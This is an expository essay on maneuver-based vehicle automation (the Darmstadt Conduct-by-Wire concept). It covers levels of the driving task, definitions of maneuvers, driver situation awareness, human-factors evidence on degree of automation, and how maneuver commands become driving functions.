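# Maneuver Commands in Automated Vehicles: Keeping the Driver at the Guidance Level

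## The levels of the driving task and the driver's place in them

In maneuver-based driving, the driver chooses what an automated car does next, and the car works out the steering, braking and accelerating. To overtake, the driver commands a lane change, for example by touching a symbol on a screen, and the automation moves the car across. The best-known version is Conduct-by-Wire, a research concept that engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt began developing in the mid-2000s. A later Darmstadt project with the car supplier Continental, PRORETA 3, put the idea into a real car. Supporters hope that drivers who keep choosing maneuvers will also keep watching the road and be able to take over when the automation fails.

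The proposal takes away one part of the driver's task and leaves another, so it needs some account of the parts.

### Navigation, guidance and stabilization

In 1970, McKnight and Adams tried to list everything a driver does and arrived at more than 1,700 tasks in 45 groups. Nobody has matched the list for scope, but it has little logical structure, as Pfromm (2016) points out in *Menschbezogener Umgang mit Systemstörungen bei teilautomatisierter manöverbasierter Fahrzeugführung*, a Darmstadt thesis on how drivers cope with system faults. Some entries are maneuvers and others are just circumstances, such as driving at night.

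In 1982, the engineer Edmund Donges described driving as three levels of control, each of which sets the target for the level below. At the navigation level, the driver picks a route through the road network. At the guidance level, the driver uses that route and the current traffic to choose a target trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow over the next stretch of road. At the stabilization level, the driver steers and works the pedals until the car's motion matches the target. Franz's 2014 thesis on controls for Conduct-by-Wire, *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen*, starts from the same three levels.

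| Level | Takes in | Passes on | Typical duration of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Destination, road network, time available | A route | Minutes, mostly before the trip |
| Guidance | The route, the road ahead, other traffic | Target path and speed | 1 second to 1 minute |
| Stabilization | Target path and speed, the car's actual motion | Movements of wheel, accelerator and brake | Under 1 second, repeated continuously |

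The durations come from Hollnagel and colleagues (2003), whose levels Pfromm roughly matches to those of Donges. The order of the levels matters more than the durations, which differ between sources. *Zum Fahrmanöverbegriff im Kontext automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Jatzkowski, Nolte and colleagues, 2021) puts guidance at milliseconds to seconds and stabilization at microseconds to milliseconds, which makes sense for a computer but not for a person.

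Donges also distinguished guidance from stabilization in a model of steering alone. Guidance is anticipatory (open-loop) control, in which the driver sees a bend coming and steers before an error occurs. Stabilization is compensatory (closed-loop) control, in which the driver notices that the car has drifted and brings it back. Guidance in this model therefore includes turning the wheel, whereas in the three-level scheme it only produces a target. When Donges fitted the steering model to data from driving simulators, the parameters of both levels changed with speed and with the curvature of the desired path.

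The levels require different amounts of attention. Practiced drivers need hardly any to stabilize the car, according to Hollnagel and colleagues, while guidance takes a lot, at least for unusual maneuvers, and comes up very often in town. Pfromm warns against treating navigation as always deliberate, guidance as always a matter of applying rules and stabilization as always a reflex, because practice turns deliberate tasks into routine ones. For example, a learner has to think about steering, and a commuter may take the usual exit without consciously deciding to.

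The Dutch psychologist John Michon proposed a similar division in 1985, and much of the English-language literature uses his terms. In Salvucci's summary (*Modeling Driver Behavior*, 2006), operational processes manipulate the controls to keep the car stable, tactical processes govern safe interaction with the surroundings and other vehicles, and strategic processes handle higher-level reasoning. Many authors treat the two schemes as interchangeable, and for most purposes they are. They differ mainly in how they define the levels. Donges defined his by the signal that passes from one loop to the next, so guidance must produce a path and a speed. Michon classified mental processes, and a tactical process need not produce such an exact output. His strategic level also covers more than navigation, including the purpose of the trip and the choice of transport.

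### Choosing a maneuver and planning a path

Guidance covers two different jobs. Deciding to overtake is a choice among a few options, and it depends on what the driver wants. Planning the curve that takes the car into the next lane is a problem of geometry and comfort, and many curves would work. Some software for automated cars separates the two jobs. Jatzkowski and colleagues describe designs in which the system first chooses an abstract behavior and only specifies in later steps how to execute it. Tanida and Pöppel, who model human driving based on research into time perception, also divide the middle of the hierarchy, though at a slightly different place. Their tactical level holds the sequence of milestones on the way to the goal, and a separate maneuver level holds actions such as passing another car or keeping a lane.

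Maneuver-based driving depends on being able to divide the guidance level between the driver and the car. Franz accurately describes the idea as moving the driver's interaction with the car from the stabilization level up to the guidance level, but the driver controls only part of guidance. In Conduct-by-Wire, the car computes comfortable trajectories within the lanes it has detected, and the driver's command selects among them. The driver can also adjust the desired speed, the time gap to the car ahead and the position within the lane, while the car determines the rest of the trajectory.

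### A lorry and an exit

Suppose a driver on a motorway wants to travel at 120 km/h and comes up behind a lorry doing 80. The driver's exit is 2 km ahead.

Taking the exit is a navigation decision, probably made before the trip. Whether to overtake is a guidance decision, but it depends partly on the route. To get from a safe distance behind the lorry to a safe distance in front, the car must gain perhaps 120 meters. At a speed difference of 40 km/h that takes about 11 seconds, in which the car covers about 360 meters. There is ample room for this 2 km before the exit, but with only 500 meters to go, a sensible driver stays behind the lorry.

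If the driver decides to pass the lorry, guidance consists of moving left, passing, moving back to the right and later entering the exit lane. It also includes choosing a gap and a moment to start each lane change. Stabilization is the steering, accelerating and braking needed throughout, including the small correction when the car leaves the lorry's slipstream and the crosswind hits it.

In manual driving, the driver does all of this. Adaptive cruise control takes over the pedals, holding a set speed and keeping a set gap to any slower vehicle in front. In partial automation, the car also steers, and the driver must supervise it at all times. In the table, partial automation means a basic system that keeps the lane but leaves lane changes to the driver. The entries for maneuver-based driving follow the division of work in Conduct-by-Wire.

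| Part of the task | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Basic partial automation | Maneuver-based driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the exit | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Decide to overtake, decide when to head for the exit lane | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver, by command |
| Plan the path of a lane change | Driver | Driver | Driver | Car |
| Steer | Driver | Driver | Car in the lane, driver between lanes | Car |
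| Accelerate and brake | Driver | Car | Car | Car |
| Watch the automation and step in | – | Driver | Driver | Driver |

The driver makes the decisions in the second row in every column, but the result of not deciding differs. In manual driving, a driver who does nothing soon hits the lorry. In the other three columns, the car slows to 80 and follows the lorry for as long as the driver lets it. The exit leaves less room for delay because it has a decision point, a place by which the driver must have chosen. Franz gives the example of a motorway that forks in a Y. Stopping there would be dangerous, so a Conduct-by-Wire car without a command takes one of the branches according to built-in rules. This keeps the car safe but may take the driver towards the wrong city.

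The last row of the table does not fit easily into Donges's scheme, which he designed for a person who does the driving. Hollnagel and colleagues added a fourth level, monitoring, between navigation and guidance. It covers the state of driver and car together, along with road signs, hazards and other traffic, and continues for most of the trip. Pfromm adopted their model because it can describe how a disturbance at one level, such as an assistance system intervening in the steering, affects the levels above.

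### What counts as a maneuver

A maneuver is a self-contained unit of driving, such as a lane change or a turn, that one can name without saying how the car carries it out. Nearly everyone who uses the word would accept that much, but published definitions differ widely beyond it. Jatzkowski and colleagues compared 25 published catalogs of maneuvers and found between 2 and 23 entries in each. Lane changes appear in 21 of the catalogs, turning in 15 and overtaking in 12. Four include being overtaken, which Jatzkowski and colleagues reject because being overtaken involves no decision. They also note that one author's definition of a maneuver, any action by a moving object, would include switching on the headlights.

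The catalogs differ in how they define a maneuver. Ernst Dickmanns, a pioneer of self-driving cars, defines it as a transition from one steady state to another, so changing lanes is a maneuver but keeping to a lane is not. Most later authors treat the states themselves as maneuvers, which is practical because the car is then always in exactly one known state. Several authors adopt Dickmanns's definition but still list "following" as a maneuver, although it is a steady state.

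People ordinarily use the word "maneuver" as Dickmanns does. When Michael Schreiber, who worked on Conduct-by-Wire, asked people to identify the maneuvers in various driving situations, they named actions such as lane changes but generally did not count following a lane or another car. Schreiber counted both kinds as maneuvers but called the first explicit and the second implicit. An explicit maneuver is one that the driver regards as complete in itself, such as a lane change. An implicit maneuver, such as following the road, continues until another maneuver begins or the trip ends. This distinction suits a command system because drivers would not want to keep telling the car to stay on the road.

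Jatzkowski and colleagues define a maneuver more strictly, as a discrete state that represents a range of possible vehicle motions and always has an intention behind it. Two maneuvers with different intentions may therefore look identical from outside. At any moment the car is in one lateral maneuver (keep lane, change lane or pass) and one longitudinal maneuver (move off, follow a road user, follow the desired speed or stop). Under this definition, overtaking is a sequence of maneuvers. Turning into another road is not a maneuver, because the route already determines the turn and only the choice of lane remains.

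Conduct-by-Wire offers "turn left" and "turn right" as commands. A driver who uses them is making a route decision with a device meant for guidance, and an unwanted turn has worse consequences than an unwanted lane change.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Much of the case for maneuver commands rests on the claim that they keep the driver "in the loop". The phrase is common but its meaning is unsettled, so Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) proposed definitions in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, after meetings among researchers and manufacturers from Europe, North America and Japan. Under their definitions, a driver who has physical control of the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who has given up physical control but still monitors is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop.

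On this definition, someone who commands maneuvers and watches the road carefully is on the loop, because the car is steering. Supporters of maneuver commands, like most participants in the debate about them, use "in the loop" more loosely, to mean taking part in the driving task and being aware of the situation. When Pfromm writes that the driver stays actively involved, the involvement consists of delegating maneuvers and setting parameters. Donges's stack of loops reconciles the two senses, because the driver has left the stabilization loop but remains in the guidance loop.

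Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defines it, has three stages: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Before overtaking the lorry, the driver sees a car in the left lane, understands that it is closing fast and expects it alongside in a few seconds. Other theorists object to this sequence. Smith and Hancock, for example, locate awareness in the continuing exchange between a person and the environment. An advantage of Endsley's definition is that researchers can measure awareness stage by stage.

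Endsley's definition of situation awareness excludes choosing an action and carrying it out. A driver can therefore order a lane change with poor situation awareness, or have excellent awareness without giving any command. Experiments are needed to test whether giving commands goes together with awareness.

Buld and colleagues (2002) hold that situation awareness in an automated car also includes the driver's knowledge of what the system is doing and how it will react. Drivers can be mistaken about this. Pfromm cites an experiment by Petermann and Kiss (2010) in which drivers switched to a different automation mode and then did not steer because they believed the car was steering.

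### Levels of automation

Levels of automation describe how much the machine does and what the person must still be ready for, whereas levels of the driving task describe which decisions are involved. The most widely used automation scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from 0 (no automation) to 5. German research often uses a scheme by Gasser and colleagues (2012), which SAE drew on, according to Pfromm. The level names in the two schemes do not correspond.

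| SAE level | Gasser and colleagues | What remains for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | Assisted | Either steering or speed control, and constant supervision |
| 2, partial automation | Partially automated | Constant supervision, readiness to take over at any moment |
| 3, conditional automation | Highly automated | Taking over when the car asks, with enough notice |
| 4, high automation | Fully automated | Nothing within the system's area of use; the car reaches a safe state by itself if nobody takes over |
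| 5, full automation | No equivalent | Nothing, on any road |

The meaning of "highly automated" varies between sources. In the scheme of Gasser and colleagues, it corresponds to SAE conditional automation, in which the driver may stop supervising. In an older scheme by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), it describes a car that steers and controls its speed while the driver remains involved, which is closer to SAE Level 2. Papers on Conduct-by-Wire also use the term loosely, so the driver of a "highly automated" car in one of them is not necessarily allowed to look away.

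Neither scale specifies who decides on the lane change. Heikoop (2019) describes Level 2 as automated control of both speed and steering, which fits both a car that changes lanes on command and one that chooses the moment itself, provided the driver supervises. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank (1978) does cover decisions, distinguishing whether the human or the machine generates the options, narrows them down, selects one and carries it out. In the version that Pfromm reproduces, the machine takes over these functions strictly in that order, so it carries out actions only at the levels where it also selects them. That version therefore has no level for a car in which the person selects the action and the machine carries it out.

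## The argument for letting the driver choose maneuvers

Maneuver-based driving falls between two simpler arrangements. In one, the driver steers with the help of separate assistance systems. In the other, the car both chooses and carries out the maneuvers while the driver supervises. Supporters of maneuver-based driving argue that the first gives the driver too many systems to manage and the second leaves the driver too little to do.

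### Too many systems

The first argument was against separate assistance systems. In *Conduct-by-wire*, Winner and Hakuli (2006) expected driver assistance to cover a large part of ordinary traffic before long. Drivers would still have to steer, brake and accelerate, and they would also have to operate more controls, watch more displays and keep track of which mode the car was in. Winner and Hakuli proposed replacing the separate systems with one that converts maneuver commands into motion. Drivers would get one consistent way of controlling the car, and engineers would no longer have to coordinate several controllers acting on the same wheels.

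Franz describes a situation in which separate systems fail the driver. A driver in the right-hand lane of a motorway, with adaptive cruise control on, starts to move left just as the vehicle ahead brakes hard and while another car is in the left blind spot. The driver now has to react immediately to warnings from two systems. Other researchers had suggested ranking the warnings by priority, but here neither can be delayed. Ranking also leaves the driver to work out the state of the whole car from the states of its parts.

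This is a good argument for integration but a rather weak one for maneuver commands, because a car that chose its own lane changes would need even fewer controls. Winner and Hakuli leave those choices to the driver because they want the driver to remain responsible for the driving, which also mattered legally under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Showing that the driver should make the decisions requires a view about which tasks drivers and automated vehicles are each good at.

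### How Conduct-by-Wire divides the work

The Darmstadt group started from a simple model of how people process information, published by Holger Luczak in 1975. In this model, a person detects a signal, recognizes it, decides what to do and acts. For example, a driver sees a red light, recognizes it as the brake light of the car ahead, decides to brake and presses the pedal. The group then asked whether people or machines do each step better.

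| Step | People are better at | Machines are better at | Who does it in Conduct-by-Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing faint sights and sounds | Sensing a wider range of signals, such as radar | Both |
| Recognize | Finding patterns in what they see and hear | Reacting quickly | Both |
| Decide | Coping with missing information and surprises | Applying fixed rules quickly and without slips | Driver, except where a fixed rule settles the matter |
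| Act | – | Doing several complex things at once, precisely | Car, while the driver monitors it |

The comparisons come from lists that began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. His eleven-entry list credited people with judgment, improvisation and inductive reasoning, among other things, and machines with speed, force, routine work and deduction. Such lists later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

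Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject Fitts's method of dividing tasks between people and machines. They argue that it treats automation as substitution, assuming a designer can hand a task to a machine without changing the rest of the work. In their view, automation changes the work itself, and people adapt their skills and routines to it. Designers should therefore ask how people and machines can get along together, rather than who does what. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds the historical criticism that Fitts's approach compared people with machines and then tried to make people perform as reliably as machines.

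Franz concedes that the method treats human thinking as a straight sequence, that it treats the strengths of people and machines as fixed and independent, and that automation can create new tasks the designer must also consider. He answers that the division of work was only the basis for developing Conduct-by-Wire, and that the developers departed from it where they had good reason.

That is a sensible way to run a project, but it doesn't really answer the objection. The last row of the table contains the kind of new task that Dekker and Woods have in mind. The driver has to monitor the car's steering and step in when it goes wrong. Drivers are given this task because somebody has to do it, and nothing in the comparison suggests that people are good at it.

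The best-known defense of the Fitts list also doesn't support using such lists to guide design, as the Darmstadt group did. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) argue that critics have treated the list unfairly. They regard it as a simple, widely applicable scientific theory that correctly describes how designers usually divide work. But they read it as an explanation of decisions designers have already made, not as a guide for new ones.

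The list also becomes outdated as machines improve. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and de Winter and Dodou grant that some of the eleven entries no longer hold. If the only reason to let drivers choose lane changes is that they choose better than computers, that reason disappears once computers choose well enough. The argument from attention would still apply even if the car made better decisions than its driver, as long as it sometimes needed the driver's help.

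### The argument from attention

De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report already outlined this argument. The report advised great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. It favored an active role for the human operator, because activity keeps people alert and helps them keep up with the situation.

Pfromm gives the clearest version for cars. To delegate maneuvers, the driver has to take in and interpret information from the surroundings. This should build up enough situation awareness for the driver to take over when the system fails. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

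1. A driver who only supervises the automation becomes passive.
2. Passive drivers lose situation awareness, and so take over late or not at all.
3. Choosing maneuvers requires reading the traffic.
4. A driver who reads the traffic in order to choose maneuvers thereby knows what is needed for a takeover.

If all four premises hold, a driver who chooses maneuvers should be a better fallback than one who only supervises. Pfromm's version leaves the last premise implicit. He treats situation awareness as a precondition of a successful takeover, which it surely is, but a driver can be aware of the situation and still fail to take over successfully.

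### What supervising does to people

The classic source for the first two premises is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over in abnormal conditions. Automating the process therefore gives people a task that, as she puts it, only someone already in control of the process could do.

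According to the vigilance experiments she cites, even people who are trying hard cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators also need a running picture of the process, which consists of the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings and takes time to build. In the plants she describes, manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act without that picture.

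Physical skill also fades, particularly the sense of how much to correct and when. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may behave like the inexperienced one, waiting for feedback instead of acting before it arrives. In terms of Donges's steering model, this operator has lost anticipatory control and has only compensatory control left.

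This applies only partly to cars, because a driver watching a busy road sees a lot happening. But the automation's own mistakes are rare, and people stop looking for rare events. Bainbridge noted that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Studies of driving support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Pfromm cites a 1999 study by de Waard and colleagues in which half the drivers did not take back control when an automated highway system failed. He also cites Brookhuis and colleagues (2009), who found that drivers became worse at monitoring traffic under automation. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies find an unsuitable level of mental workload under partial automation, while others find about the same level as in manual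 driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road are also mixed.

The half of participants in de Waard's study who did nothing also pose a problem for the argument. They thought the system would intervene, and a driver who was following the traffic well could make the same mistake about the car.

### What choosing adds

Supervision may well make people passive, but it doesn't follow that letting them choose maneuvers would prevent this. Showing that requires experiments that vary which part of a task the person keeps.

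In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system that later failed, and varied how much control they kept. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended heavily on their level of control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. This result has encouraged designers to look for intermediate levels of automation that keep the operator involved. It supports the argument well for decisions, but the experiment measured decision time and did not test whether people could catch a vehicle drifting out of its lane.

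In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, including that one, in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers used four task stages, nearly the same as the Darmstadt group's steps: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage or reached a later one. Because few of the papers reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions by their statistically significant differences. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

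More automation improved performance when the automation worked (average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments), but worsened it when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness also declined on average as automation increased (−0.29 over 11 experiments), although only five of those experiments showed a decline, while four showed no effect and two showed an improvement. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

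The most relevant result for maneuver commands comes from six experiments in which the automation went from analyzing information to selecting actions. The benefit in normal operation rose to +0.68, but the harm after a breakdown grew from −0.34 to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues inferred that people who actively choose what to do keep the awareness they need to take over. For a general finding, this is strong support for letting the driver choose the maneuvers.

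There are two reasons to be careful with it. First, only two of the six experiments behind the figure of −0.90 measured manual performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team took part in both. Second, and more importantly, the comparison only partly fits Conduct-by-Wire. In these experiments, when automation stops at analyzing information, the person both selects the action and carries it out, whereas a Conduct-by-Wire driver selects the action and the car carries it out. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that, where manual recovery matters, people stay involved in carrying out actions as well as choosing them.

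An older experiment separates the two more directly, and its results count against maneuver commands. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which either the person or the computer generated the options, selected one and implemented it. Automating the implementation helped most as long as everything worked, but when the automation failed, people who had been out of the implementation recovered worse. Situation awareness was higher when the computer did the selecting. This is a single experiment on a task unlike driving, and its result on awareness goes against the average in the meta-analysis. Still, it tested something close to the division of labor in Conduct-by-Wire, and the worse recovery after failures is the weakness a skeptic would expect.

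Researchers also disagree about whether such laboratory findings apply to experienced people doing real work. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that features of the simulation, the measures and the results made this a poor test ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). In a related exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from its level of automation, because such systems behave in ways that simple ones do not.

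In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues confirmed some of the earlier laboratory results with expert participants in a complex simulation that had three realistic levels of automation.

Drivers are hard to place in either group, because they have years of practice at driving, like the experts, but usually no training in supervising a machine. Onnasch and colleagues looked for an effect of expertise in their data and found none, though only three of their experiments used experts. The general evidence makes it plausible that choosing maneuvers is better than choosing nothing, but it gives much less reason to think that a driver who chooses maneuvers will take over as well as one who has been steering.

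### Choosing without looking

The premise that choosing maneuvers requires reading the traffic holds in a manually driven car, but not necessarily in a Conduct-by-Wire car. A driver who changes lanes manually without looking will eventually hit something. In a Conduct-by-Wire car, a driver stuck behind a lorry could touch the symbol for "left" without checking the mirror. If the neighboring lane is occupied, the car keeps checking for up to ten seconds and moves over if a gap appears.

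Bainbridge describes the same problem in control rooms. Operators were traditionally told to log a steady process's readings so that they would pay attention to it. This didn't work reliably, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. A maneuver command demands more thought than a log entry, since the driver must at least want to change lanes. But a driver can decide to overtake after looking only at the lorry ahead, and may not notice a vehicle approaching from behind.

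The designer therefore has to choose between having the car check every command thoroughly, which gives the driver less reason to look, and letting it carry out the driver's mistakes. According to German accident statistics that Pfromm cites, driver error accounted for 69 percent of recorded accidents in 2014. Many of those errors would have been poor choices, such as pulling out into too small a gap, which keeping the driver at the guidance level does nothing to prevent. A car that checks commands can catch some of them, but the checking weakens the argument that choosing maneuvers keeps the driver attentive.

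### Long stretches without a choice

On an empty motorway, the driver has very little to choose. The car follows the road and holds the desired speed on its own. At 120 km/h, a driver whose next exit is 50 km away could go 25 minutes without needing to give a command. That is nearly the half hour after which, according to Bainbridge, monitoring breaks down.

In town, by contrast, the driver has decisions to make at almost every junction. Maneuver commands therefore give the driver the most to do where the surroundings are already demanding, and the least on monotonous roads, where attention is most likely to drift. Designers could have the car ask for extra decisions on quiet stretches, but requests that serve no purpose would have the same weakness as the log.

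Defenders reasonably reply that relief from steering frees the driver to think further ahead. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth during emergencies involving the aircraft itself, apparently because they did not have to fly at the same time. In abnormal environmental conditions, however, they planned in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions for them. Drivers also have less to gain from such relief, since practiced drivers devote hardly any attention to stabilizing the car.

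### The wrong kind of awareness

Even if choosing maneuvers makes drivers look at the road often, it may not help them notice that the steering has failed, because the two tasks require different information. Choosing a lane change requires knowing the gaps, speeds and distance to the exit, whereas noticing a steering failure requires knowing the car's position in its lane and what the automation should be doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behavior in the variables they use for their task, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in other variables. Pfromm's drivers in the PRORETA 3 car fitted this pattern, since they understood that their job was to give commands but neglected to monitor the system.

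The short time available to react makes the problem worse. A car 1.9 meters wide, traveling at 120 km/h in the middle of a 3.75-meter lane, reaches the lane marking in about 1.6 seconds if the steering fails and turns it just one degree off its line. Bainbridge thought that when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even an up-to-date picture of the process would be useless to the operator, and only a reliable automatic response would do. Knowing about the surrounding traffic does not help the driver much with a fault like this.

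The argument looks stronger for problems that develop more slowly and are visible in the traffic. A driver who is planning to overtake a lorry is probably watching it, and should notice if the car fails to slow down behind it. Whether choosing maneuvers helps should therefore depend on the kind of failure, and an experiment that tested only one kind could easily be misleading.

Finally, the driver has to be able to steer out of trouble as well as notice it. Choosing maneuvers gives practice in judging gaps and planning ahead but not in handling the wheel, so manual skill may decay just as it would under pure supervision. Fitts and his co-authors made the same point in 1951 about pilots who rely too much on the autopilot. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. A Conduct-by-Wire driver can take manual control at any time by steering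 or braking, which switches the system off, but the drivers who most need the practice don't do this because they like using the system too much.

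## How a maneuver command becomes motion

Conduct-by-Wire grew out of work on new kinds of controls. In a by-wire car, electronic signals carry the driver's inputs to the actuators that steer and brake, so the driver's control needs no mechanical or hydraulic link to the wheels and can take almost any form. Hermann Winner and O. Heuss surveyed such controls at a Darmstadt colloquium in March 2005. Landau and Winner (2005) collected the colloquium's papers in *2. Darmstädter Kolloquium*. Later theses from the project cite the survey as a source of the concept.

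Another paper from the colloquium illustrates the clutter that Winner wanted to remove. Bettina Abendroth and colleagues compared the adaptive cruise controls of three cars. To change the gap to the vehicle ahead, the driver pressed a button repeatedly in the BMW, turned a small wheel on the center console in the Mercedes and moved a slider on a lever in the Audi. The drivers, 22 in the BMW and 36 in the other two cars, found all three systems easy rather than difficult to operate. However, they used only one system at a time, and the complaint behind Conduct-by-Wire is about using several at once.

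In Winner and Hakuli's 2006 concept, the car converts the driver's commands into a motion vector (roughly, how fast it should move and in which direction), and by-wire systems produce that motion. The single vector was meant to spare engineers from coordinating competing functions. The later design only partly achieves this, since it still coordinates several functions, but in one place.

The German Research Foundation funded two projects. According to TU Darmstadt's project summary, *Conduct-by-Wire 2*, the first ran from April 2008 to April 2010 and examined whether the concept was feasible on motorways. The second extended it to rural roads and cities. Automotive engineers developed the driving functions, while ergonomists designed the controls and displays and studied whether drivers accepted them.

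### The commands

The final catalog, which Franz gives for use on all types of road, has six maneuvers and three parameters. The driver has to command five of the maneuvers.

| Entry | Type | What it does or which values it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the road | Implicit maneuver | Keeps the car on the road, including braking, standing and moving off |
| Straight ahead | Explicit maneuver | Takes the car straight on at a junction |
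| Change lane left | Explicit maneuver | Moves the car one lane to the left |
| Change lane right | Explicit maneuver | Moves the car one lane to the right |
| Turn left | Explicit maneuver | Takes the car into a road on the left |
| Turn right | Explicit maneuver | Takes the car into a road on the right |
| Desired speed | Parameter | The speed the driver would like to travel at |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | Parameter | 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds |
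| Position within the lane | Parameter | Center, or 10 or 20 percent of the lane width to the left or right |

Because the gap is set as a time, the distance grows with speed. At 120 km/h, the shortest setting keeps the car 33 meters behind the vehicle in front, and the longest 83 meters.

The position setting lets a driver keep away from, say, a lorry in the next lane. In a motorway lane 3.75 meters wide, the largest shift is 75 centimeters, or 20 percent of the lane's width. In a 3-meter lane, 20 percent is 60 centimeters, but a centered car 1.9 meters wide has only 55 centimeters to spare on each side. The shift would put the car over the line unless the software limited it.

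*User-Defined Voice and Mid-Air Gesture Commands* (Detjen, Faltaous and colleagues, 2019) uses another version of the catalog, with nine maneuvers taken from Michael Schreiber's thesis on Conduct-by-Wire. Five are the explicit maneuvers in the table, and the other four are starting, holding at a stop line, holding at the side of the road and parking. In Franz's version, starting and stopping in traffic are part of following the road, and there is no command for pulling over or parking.

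### What the car does without a command

With no command, the car follows the road. A command for an explicit maneuver interrupts this, and the car automatically resumes following the road when the maneuver is complete. If the driver brakes or steers in either state, the car returns to manual driving.

Following the road sounds simple, but roads fork, end and gain lanes. The car therefore always needs a default path, and Franz lists the rules for choosing it:

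- On a priority road, the car stays on the priority road.
- On any other road, it continues in the same direction.
- If no path continues in that direction, it stops in town. On rural roads and motorways it takes the path furthest to the right.
- If one lane becomes several, it takes the leftmost lane in town and the rightmost elsewhere.

The catalog needs a command for going straight ahead because of the first rule. Where a priority road bends left at a junction, a car that follows the road goes left too, so a driver who wants to go straight has to command it.

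Outside towns, the last rule is based on German law, which generally requires drivers to keep right. In towns, the developers found no legal rule about which of the new lanes to take, so they chose the left one, assuming that parked or stopped vehicles block the right one more often.

An odd consequence of the third rule is that, if the driver gives no command when approaching the end of the road at a rural T-junction, the car gives way to other traffic and then turns right.

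### From maneuvers to driving functions

A command such as "change lane left" does not specify a steering angle or acceleration. *Entwicklung und Evaluierung eines kooperativen Interaktionskonzepts an Entscheidungspunkten* (Geyer, 2013), a thesis on decisions during maneuvers, describes an architecture in which a component called the maneuver control receives the command. It then selects one longitudinal and one lateral driving function based on the current situation. Driving functions are control programs that calculate the trajectory and operate the actuators. A car behind a lorry, for example, needs a vehicle-following function to set its speed and a lane-following function to steer it. For a lane change, the maneuver control has to replace the lateral function.

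Pairing a longitudinal function with a lateral one makes the system easier to extend, because engineers can change one and keep the other. Geyer later wanted the car to stop at certain points in a junction until the driver or the automation decided it could go on. This required a new longitudinal function for the braking, while the lateral function already running kept the car on its planned path.

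With explicit commands, the automation doesn't have to infer from the driver's behavior that a lane change is coming, as some assistance systems try to do. It also doesn't have to resolve conflicts between its steering inputs and the driver's, as it would in H-Mode, a concept in which both act on the controls continuously.

In *Development and Validation of Manoeuvre-based Driver Assistance Functions for Conduct-by-wire*, Hakuli, Kluin and colleagues (2010) listed the driving functions they thought the car needed, then tried to show that the list was incomplete. They based the first list on what existing assistance systems could do, such as following a lane or a vehicle. They then simplified real driving tasks of increasing difficulty, rebuilt them in CarMaker, a three-dimensional vehicle simulator, and looked for tasks that the car could not finish with the listed functions alone. Each failure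 meant that a function was missing or that an existing one didn't work well enough, so they could improve the list and try again.

In these simulations, a script replaced the human driver. For each task, the researchers worked out by hand the places and events at which a driver would have to give a command, and scripted the commands at those points.

Hakuli and colleagues say this approach guarantees an objective analysis of how complete the list is, which seems too strong. Looking for failures is a good way to find gaps, but it finds only those that the chosen tasks expose. According to Geyer, this early work covered only roads outside towns and left out junctions where traffic crosses at the same level. The script was also given the task in advance. The simulations could therefore show that the car completes a trip when it gets the right commands at the right time, but not that a person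 would give them.

### What the car has to sense

A maneuver command selects from paths that the car has already prepared. According to Franz, the car first detects lanes in its own direction, oncoming lanes and lanes that cross its path. It then calculates comfortable trajectories within them and gives every point on a trajectory a maximum speed based on how sharply the path curves there.

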